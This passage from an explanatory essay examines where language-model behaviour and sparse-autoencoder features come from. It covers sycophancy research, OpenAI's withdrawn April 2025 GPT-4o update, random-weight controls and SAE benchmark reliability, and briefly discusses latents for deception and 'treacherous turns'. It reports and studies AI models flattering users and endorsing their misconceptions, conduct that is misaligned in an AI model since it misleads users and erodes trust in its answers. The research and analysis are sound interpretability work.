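Software can also insert information about the user into the prompt. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages designed to draw out sycophancy. They counted agreement as inappropriate if the model endorsed a claim that needed correction or qualification. Inserting a profile of the user directly before the message raised such agreement by about 7 percentage points, whereas a long neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. Programmers script the software to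 insert the profile, but none of them wrote a rule that the model should agree more with users whose profiles it has.

### Behaviour that people ask for

Behaviour that developers deliberately train for falls between these two cases. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they show the model examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and further training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers can also write principles and have another language model grade answers against them. With each method, people state an aim, but gradient descent determines how the model meets it internally. The model can also learn something that nobody intended.

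Sycophancy is the best-studied example. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 properties, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict from these comparisons which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive properties. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single property changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

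The reward model for Claude 2 had a similar weakness. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because Sharma and colleagues had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Training against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy, and some forms of it were present before reinforcement learning began.

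Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a modest bias among raters can turn into a larger change in behaviour. In the usual reward model, the gap between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. Suppose raters prefer agreement with a false belief to a correction 62% of the time. The reward gap Δ is then ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. Let $p$ be the model's probability of agreeing before this training and $p'$ the probability afterwards. If all agreeing answers have the same reward, and so do all corrections, ideal training gives

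$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\beta\Delta}$$

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. With β = 2, a model that agreed 30% of the time would end up agreeing 53% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.6%. A model that never agreed would not start. This kind of training amplifies a tendency that is already there.

The reward can favour correction on average even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. For example, if an agreeing answer beats nine different corrections 55% of the time but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time, its average log-odds of winning are about −0.28.

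Shapira and colleagues also measured the reward gap. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Since they had instructed the model to agree or correct, the percentages might differ for answers it gives without such instructions.

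Other recent results suggest that preference data is a weaker cause than many researchers had assumed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that agreeing is often right. In three datasets, they measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. A dataset's bias towards agreement evidently depends a lot on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge.

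Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on each of three open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models already had at least 92% of the score they would have after preference training. However, commercial models that had been through preference training wrote many of the SFT examples, so those examples may have passed on some of the raters' bias. The three models are also small. I think preference data is one cause of sycophancy but not the only one, and its effect varies a good deal between models.

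Written principles can have similar side effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasised these values or played them down. Emphasising them increased inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Values picked at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it, so the experiment shows that a well-meant principle can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show that principles usually have this effect.

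A model can also apply what it learns to cases that were not in its training. *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) reports that latents for addressing someone could be used to steer sycophancy only in post-trained models. It also describes a model trained to answer a user labelled "John" instead of "user". That model was about as sycophantic towards names that had not appeared in that training, whereas a script written for John would have applied only to him.

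### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The episode involved both training and a system prompt, and people at first confused the two.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

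Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 2 points on the thumbs ratings. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and the ratings for 20%, flattery costs 0.4 points overall. If the shares are 60% and 40%, it earns 0.2, and training now pushes towards it. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI didn't publish its own.)

OpenAI's written principles for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains that OpenAI starts from those principles and uses signals such as user ratings to teach models how to apply them. The company admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback in this GPT‑4o update. The model learned to be sycophantic despite the written principles, and OpenAI's tests failed to catch it. Standard evaluations looked good, the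 users who tried the model seemed to like it, and no test before release tracked sycophancy specifically, though some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, 27 April, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025) published a comparison of the old and new prompts, which somebody had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

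Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" phrase didn't cause the problem, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. The change of prompt had looked like proof that a scripted line was the cause, especially as an OpenAI employee had said that the original system message had unintended effects. Other observers reported that the phrase had been there for much longer.

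The new prompt didn't change the model's weights, but the rollback replaced the updated model. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't separate the effects of the individual modifications, so we can't say how much the thumbs ratings contributed. It also doesn't discuss any latents in its accounts.

### A stock phrase in Tülu 3

Learned behaviour can look even more scripted than GPT-4o's flattery did. Tülu 3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, sometimes includes the sentence "I hope it is correct" in its answers to maths problems. A user who saw this repeatedly might reasonably suspect that a programmer had written the sentence into the software.

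Jiang and colleagues traced it to the training data. They ran 10,000 of Tülu 3's SFT examples through a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used an SAE on that model to label the text. Latents for maths, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts tended to co-occur with latents for "hope" in the responses. The team read the examples and found the sentence, which had begun as a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data. It is unclear whether anyone meant Tülu 3 to learn it.

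The team then wrote new prompts to find out what triggers the sentence. Tülu 3 had learned to produce it when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and it sometimes did so on coding problems of this kind too. Single-part problems without a character triggered it less often. The related model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never produced it. So a person did write an instruction, but for another model, and Tülu 3 learned its own rough rule for when to use the sentence. The SAE was used to analyze the dataset, so this experiment doesn't identify any latent inside Tülu 3.

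A fixed-looking response is therefore weak evidence of a script. Finding a latent is also weak evidence of learning. An SAE trained on the compiled model that counts x's could well find a latent for `is_x`, even though a person wrote that variable. Lindner and colleagues note that training could in principle arrive at the weights of their compiled models. Two networks could then have the same weights, latents and behaviour, even though a person wrote one and gradient descent produced the other. We could tell them apart only by how each was built. A good place to start looking for a script behind a chatbot's flattery is its system prompt, its filters and the instructions used to produce its training data.

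## Would the same features appear in a model that had learned nothing?

A latent that nobody scripted may still come from the text rather than from training. We can check by giving the same network random weights, so that it has learned nothing, then running the same text through it and training a new SAE on the activations. If its latents look as good as those of a trained model, then a latent's looking good isn't evidence that the model learned it.

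### A precedent from image recognition

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this kind of control to saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. People often judged these maps by eye, which can mislead. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, will trace the outline of a bird without using any classifier, so a map that traces the outline can look convincing without showing why the classifier answered "bird".

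The team replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, working back from the output layer, and compared the new maps with the originals. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM didn't change, however much of the network the team randomised. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, as they should if they depend on what the classifier learned. In a second test, the team trained classifiers on shuffled labels until the classifiers had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that looks the same for such a classifier as for a properly trained one can't show how either connects images with labels.

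Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients, for example, roughly multiplies each pixel by how sensitive the output is to it. After the team had randomised many layers, its maps still showed the bird because the image was part of the calculation, although their signed correlation with the original maps had dropped to zero almost immediately. Similarly, an SAE's latents could reflect the input text even if the model's weights were random.

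This kind of test has limits. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an untrained network's architecture already processes images in a particular way. The outcome also depends on the task, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. So a method that fails a randomisation test in one setting may still be informative in another.

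### Five versions of each model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the control on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it replaced;
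- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (embeddings are the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token);
- the "step 0" model, which has the actual starting weights from before Pythia's training;
- a noise control, in which the weights are the trained ones but every token gets a fresh random list each time it occurs, so that even "the" never has the same list twice.

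They trained a separate SAE for each version and layer they examined, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and 32 latents could be active on any one token. They trained every part of the SAEs, whereas Korznikov and colleagues froze random parts of the SAE and did not alter the language model.

To score the latents, the team picked 100 at random from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them. They then used fuzzing, a test introduced by Paulo and colleagues. The same model saw passages with certain tokens marked and had to judge, from the description alone, whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

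Trained and random models got similar scores, while the noise control scored at about the level of guessing. The team's appendix gives individual results for 16 randomly chosen latents from each version of the largest model. These average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.84 to 0.87 for the three random ones, and 0.49 for the noise control. The sample is small, but the larger samples show the same pattern.

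Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random models, and often far worse for the noise control. Another common measure is how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. This measure doesn't allow a comparison, because a random model predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

Heap and colleagues varied the setup to see whether the result depended on it. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text or moderately changing the number of latents made little difference. On the 1-billion-parameter model, they also tried a deliberately weak SAE, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. It reconstructed activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its latents got similar scores. However, training SAEs on only 1 million tokens made the scores fall sharply in the later layers, so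 the scores aren't completely insensitive to the setup.

### Why random weights still give readable latents

Language is sparse before any model processes it. Each position in a text holds one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so any given token is absent almost everywhere. A random model assigns each token a random list of numbers, and the list is the same every time that token appears. The residual stream carries the list forward because each layer only adds to it, and each layer computes its addition with random but fixed weights. The word "vegetables" therefore pushes the activation in much the same direction wherever it appears, and an SAE can devote a latent to that direction. In the noise control, "vegetables" has no direction of its own, so an SAE cannot devote a latent to it.

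An invented case shows how such a latent could pass for something more interesting. Suppose an SAE on an untrained model has a latent that is active only on the token "master". The passages that the describing model happens to see are film dialogue, such as "Yes, master" and "As you wish, master", so it labels the latent "servile address". Now the fuzzing test begins. Out of 50 passages with "master" correctly marked, the judge accepts 40 and rejects 10 where the word comes from "master bedroom" or "master's degree". Out of 50 with some other word marked, it wrongly accepts 2. For a judge that only answers yes or no, the score is the average of the two success rates:

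$$\frac{0.80 + 0.96}{2} = 0.88$$

This is slightly above the average for the sampled latents from the trained Pythia model. The test didn't check whether the latent is active on "my lord" or "your humble servant", as it should be if the label were right. In most of the incorrectly marked passages, the marked words were ordinary ones such as "Tuesday", which are easy to recognize as not servile.

Heap and colleagues' appendix contains real cases much like this. One latent from a fully random version of the largest model activates on the fragment "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "parcourez". Its description is "Polite expressions of gratitude", perhaps because the fragment also appears in "merci beaucoup", and its score is 0.946. Another latent, from a random model with trained embeddings, activates on the word "hand". Its description refers to body parts and objects held in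 the hand, although most of the published examples are the phrase "on the other hand". Its score is 0.917.

### Toy models of preserved and amplified superposition

The explanation above concerns single tokens. Heap and colleagues also investigated a more general possibility, in which text is already in superposition when it reaches the network and a random network preserves or even adds to this structure.

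Preservation is easiest to see for a single multiplication by a weight matrix. Let $z$ be a list of feature strengths, few of them large at any one time, and let the columns of a matrix $D$ be the directions of those features. The data are then $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The strengths $z$ stay the same, and only the directions change, from the columns of $D$ to those of $WD$. For example, three features might have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and $W$ might send these to (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−3, −1). If only the second feature is present, at strength 3, the activation changes from (0, 3) to (3, 3), which is 3 times the new direction (1, 1). A sparse description still exists even if the matrix is completely random.

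A real network also contains nonlinear steps, so the team passed three sparse features, squeezed into two dimensions, through a small random network with a ReLU. When plotted, the inputs formed arms along the feature directions. The outputs also formed arms, with fewer points between them, which suggests that the network had sharpened the structure.

They then tried a larger version with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five active at a time, and trained SAEs with different sparsity penalties to compare how sparse each description was at a given accuracy. The descriptions of the original data were far sparser than those of pure noise with the same mean and variance. After both had gone through a random network, the gap was small, because even the noise now had a fairly sparse description. So a random network can produce sparse structure from inputs that had none.

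The results for language were less clear. When the team applied the same procedure to GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, these were easier to describe sparsely than matching noise, but the difference was smaller than in the toy data. Passing either the GloVe vectors or the noise through a random network made them easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms are plausible and leave open which matters more in transformers. Sparse structure alone does not make latents readable. The SAEs for the noise control also had only 32 latents active at a time, but the describing model could not interpret them.

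### Latents that random models don't seem to have

Similar average scores don't mean that the SAEs found the same latents. To compare the kinds of latent, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one spreads over the vocabulary. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activity, in its top examples, that falls on token $t$. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "master" has entropy 0. If 10% of its activity is on "lord" instead, its entropy is 0.33. If it is equally active on five titles, its entropy is ln 5, about 1.61.

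In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, so latents in later layers were less tied to single tokens. In the random models it stayed low at every depth. The 16 published latents per version of the largest model illustrate this. The table gives their average entropy in the early and later layers. (The published values appear to be on a compressed scale, so the comparison matters more than the size of the numbers.)

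| Version of the model | Layers 0–8 | Layers 12–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| All weights random | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Step 0 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Noise control | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The noise control has the highest entropy in the table because its latents are active on arbitrary tokens, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. A better sign is a latent that is active on many different tokens and still fits its description. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against score for each latent in the largest model. In random models, the more tokens a latent covered, the worse its description usually fitted. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and high scores. One of them, in layer 16, is described as "Numbers often used as identifiers", and its published examples include street addresses in Switzerland, Italy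 and Germany. It scored 0.957, although the numbers in the addresses are all different.

Entropy can also fail to detect learning. A latent that is active on "master" only when a servant is speaking would have an entropy of 0, and so would one that is active on the word in any context. The random model could produce the second latent by looking up the token, but the first requires the model to use the surrounding words. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't show that a latent is trivial, but it is a reason to check the contexts in which the latent is active.

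Trained models also have many single-token latents. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million latents from five models, found them concentrated in layer 0. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and looked at the latents that reappeared in nearly all of them. Some were active on a single word or a few synonyms, and others on a concept that many different words can express. A latent for one word may well be a real feature that the model uses. The random control shows only that such latents can also appear in an untrained model.

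Some older controls had separated trained from random models more clearly. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which kept the individual weights but destroyed their arrangement. The SAE on the shuffled model had many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". It also had latents that were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or mathematical text, which the team couldn't make sense of. The interpretability scores also separated the trained one-layer model from the random one, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge, and they partly did so for the small Pythia models.

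Bricken's team used a harder test, which may explain some of the difference. Their judging model had to predict how strongly a latent would activate, on examples from across its whole range of strengths. In fuzzing, a judging model only has to recognise whether the marks are in the right place. Bricken's team also studied the neuron layer, while Heap and colleagues studied the residual stream, which carries each token's own list of numbers forward and may therefore favour single-token latents.

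Heap and colleagues also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on models trained on chess games, where SAEs on trained and random models again differed. Chess is a demanding control because a record of the moves doesn't state where every piece is. A latent for "white has a knight in the centre" would require the model to track earlier moves, and a random model hasn't been trained to do that.

### Is the problem the SAE or the score?

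The first version of the paper appeared in January 2025 under the title "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". Some readers compared it to a well-known neuroscience demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent activity in a dead salmon. If that comparison were right, SAEs would be finding meaning where there is none.

Several SAE researchers disagreed. By one account of the discussion on Twitter, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results but thought that the scoring pipeline explained part of them. Leo Gao, who had worked on SAEs at OpenAI, also blamed the evaluation methods. He said he would bet strongly that latents from random networks are qualitatively much worse than those from real language models. Another researcher noticed that the three latents from random weights that the paper then gave as examples each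 responded to a single token. Such latents are the easiest to describe, because "active on this word" is a complete and correct hypothesis.

The latents in Heap and colleagues' later appendix support this reply. Besides giving high scores to word detectors, the pipeline can give low scores to latents that look specific. In layer 28 of the trained model, one latent's published examples are all about the company Procter & Gamble. The describing model wrote only that the latent responds to "Short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and the score was 0.713. A better description would presumably have scored higher. If this happens often in the later layers, where latents depend more on context, the trained model's average is too low and the real gap between trained and random models is larger than the measured one.

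Heap and colleagues also renamed their paper for ICLR 2026. The new title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, places the failure in the metrics rather than in SAEs themselves. They now claim that the scores are similar "in many settings" and describe the usual metrics as useful but insufficient. They recommend that researchers routinely run a random baseline and develop measures of how abstract a latent is.

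The reply doesn't make the scores evidence of learning. Before 2025, a researcher could report that an SAE's latents scored 0.85 on average and expect readers to infer that the SAE had uncovered what the model knows. The results from random models rule out that inference, whichever part of the pipeline is at fault. A fairer test would include difficult cases, which for the label "servile address" would be passages where a servant says "my lord" and advertisements for master bedrooms. A latent for servility would pass on both, but a latent that fires only on the token "master" would miss the servant and wrongly fire on the bedrooms.

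### What this means for praise and deception

Heap and colleagues compared averages over many latents, so their result doesn't show that any particular latent in a trained model comes from the text alone. That explanation looks unlikely for the sycophantic praise latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. The flattering lines in its top examples share very few words, and nothing in a random model would lead it to represent them by the same direction. The explanation looks even less likely for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which responds to Korean text and to photographs, because a random network assigns unrelated directions to the English and Korean names.

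The deception latents vary more in this respect. A random model would very likely contain latents for the tokens "secret", "lie" and "betray", and a search of millions of latents for anything related to deception would find them. Their top examples would be full of spies and traitors. The "treacherous turns" latent is more likely to have been learned, because its examples include a business practice that a writer can describe without any word for treachery.

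Nobody outside Anthropic can run the untrained control on Claude 3 Sonnet, because its weights aren't public, but anyone can run it on an open model. A researcher who finds a latent for deception in an open model could run the same search on a copy with random weights, then test the latents from both models on stories about deception that never use the usual words for it.

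## Are the features in the language model, or made by the tool that looks for them?

A language model may have learned a lot about flattery without dividing it up the way an SAE does. The SAE's random starting weights, sparsity setting and number of latents can each affect what a latent stands for. To find out how much the tool contributes, researchers have tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, replaced parts of SAEs with random numbers, and trained the same SAE repeatedly to see whether the same latents appear.

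### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare with an SAE's latents, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them together at varying strengths. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time, so their size and sparsity matched the data. SAEs trained on real models lack this advantage because nobody knows the correct numbers.

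The team tried four designs. TopK keeps only the most active latents on each token. BatchTopK does this across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries in which the smaller ones must also reconstruct the activation on their own.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. An SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions can be combined in an enormous number of ways, and many of those combinations come close to any given activation.

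In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The most common tenth of the features accounted for about 63% of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features. A feature for a rare kind of deception could easily be among those it misses.

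TopK's success is hard to interpret. When Korznikov's team later tried TopK on a real model, SAEs with random parts scored about as well as fully trained ones, and the team suggests that TopK's earlier advantage came from the simplified data. But the team also argues that these scores can't show whether an SAE has found the right features. If that is true, the result doesn't show that TopK fails to find them.

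### Replacing parts of the SAE with random numbers

For their main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, two open models from Google and Meta. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps its random starting direction, and only the encoder learns when the latent should be active.
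- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what a latent responds to stay random. Training can still adjust its threshold and its direction in the decoder.

If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned good directions, a fully trained SAE should score much higher than a restricted one. In the team's main comparison of interpretability, measured by detection, the restricted SAE scored 0.87 and the fully trained one scored 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing.

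Another test, sparse probing, measures how accurately the best single latent distinguishes texts that have some property from texts that don't, such as positive reviews from negative ones. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. For example, the researchers take latent values from "Tokyo" and insert them into "Paris" to see whether the model will place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

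| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match full training, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The table shows that the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither does well on both tests. Across both models and all the restricted versions, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs each, the significance tests could also have missed real differences. Full training usually helps, but much less than one would expect if the scores measured how well an SAE has found the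 model's features.

The editing scores from the other two layers are even weaker evidence. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first part, 1 on the second and 0.5 overall. On Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527. Since a broken SAE can score almost as well as a working one, a small gap in editing scores is weak evidence of how well either SAE works.

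### How random is a soft-frozen SAE?

The soft-frozen decoder had learned more than its name suggests. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction $r$, and the language model has a feature in a direction $t$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The latent can therefore move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

which has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, so it satisfies the constraint. Its similarity with the feature is 0.6, while two unrelated directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature. This is correct, but a latent at 0.6 can still carry a lot of information about it.

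The team also tried tighter limits. When each latent had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, it could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with the feature. Probing accuracy fell to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. The team regards this as stable, given how little the latents could move, though probing accuracy fell more than a third of the way from 0.72 to chance.

The encoder learned freely in both versions with a restricted decoder. This matters because the interpretability test depends on when a latent is active, not on the direction it writes. The encoder can still learn to respond to polite language when the decoder is frozen. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Some of the readable latents in the restricted SAEs had abstract descriptions, including one for words that express kindness and positive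 traits. Someone could easily include a latent with that description in a list of sycophancy features.

The experiment shows that good scores on these tests don't prove that an SAE has found the directions the language model uses. It doesn't show that the model lacks such directions. Every version of the SAE took activations from a trained model as input, and even a random direction can capture some of what that model has learned. In the control by Heap and colleagues, by contrast, the language model itself had random weights. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

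### Can we trust the benchmarks?

Many of these tests come from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of its evaluations. Chanin first ran each one five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, a difference between two single-run scores was reliable only if it was at least 0.035. Korznikov's frozen decoder and fully trained SAE differed by less than this on the same test, 0.03, although averaging over three runs makes a smaller difference detectable.

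A more serious problem was that scores on two evaluations, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, fell as the SAEs trained when 500 latents were ablated. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that an SAE is best before training. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male, and tests whether ablating a few latents removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether ablating the latents for one category, such as a profession, damages the classifier for that category but not the others.

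Chanin also trained four very similar kinds of SAE, three times each, and tested which of 34 scores could reliably distinguish them. Only seven could, and four of those measure reconstruction. On several of the others, a different kind of SAE scored best in each of the three sets of runs, so a researcher who trained each kind once would have picked the best one largely by luck.

The most reliable evaluation was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It distinguished very different SAEs well but had trouble with similar ones. Chanin also checked some evaluations on artificial data with known features. He couldn't do this for auto-interpretability, which needs real text, or for causal editing, which needs a real language model. Auto-interpretability scores were fairly repeatable in his tests, but this doesn't show that they measure the right thing.

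Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that interpretability scores can rise while reconstruction gets worse. They trained SAEs on small samples of activations, chosen either at random or to be as different from one another as possible. The SAEs trained on the more varied samples scored higher for interpretability in 79% of comparisons, but they generally reconstructed the model's activations less well. In some cases, SAEs trained on 1% of the data also scored higher for interpretability than those trained on all of it.

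### Do two SAEs find the same latents?

A simpler check is to train an SAE twice on the same activations with different random starting weights. If the latents were already in the language model, both runs should produce roughly the same ones.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used an algorithm to match the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, maximizing their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

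They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model. About 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unshared latents were poor, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. That latent's closest match in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. An easily interpreted latent can therefore be missing when someone trains the SAE again.

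The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries and more active latents. SAEs with the older penalty on total strength agreed more than TopK SAEs did, even though TopK was the design that recovered the known features in Korznikov's artificial data. Agreement is useful evidence, but it could also come from a shared random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, which could make latents from different layers look more alike.

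Some agreement between SAEs would occur by chance. In a space of 128 dimensions, a random direction's best match among a thousand other random directions typically has a cosine similarity of just under 0.3. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, therefore compares real SAEs with random dictionaries. With limited training, reconstruction could seem to have stopped improving while the similarity between two SAEs was still within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training made their directions more similar, but agreement on when latents were active and what effects they had lagged behind.

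*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) gives an example from a small transformer trained on a mathematical task. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It levelled off at an average similarity of 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. Stopping training when the reconstruction error levelled off would have produced directions that depended almost entirely on the seed.

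The amount of distinct training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK, the share of latents that matched the large-data SAE under Paulo and Belrose's criterion was 2.2% at 5 million activations, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For the older design with a ReLU encoder, it rose from 28.4% at 5 million to 47.3% at 50 million. In most cases, the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations about as well as the large-data SAE.

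This test varied the training data, not the random seed, and the SAEs may well have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues publish as examples, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the starting weights differed. If they were the same, SAEs with different starting weights would probably agree even less.

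### Different latents for the same information

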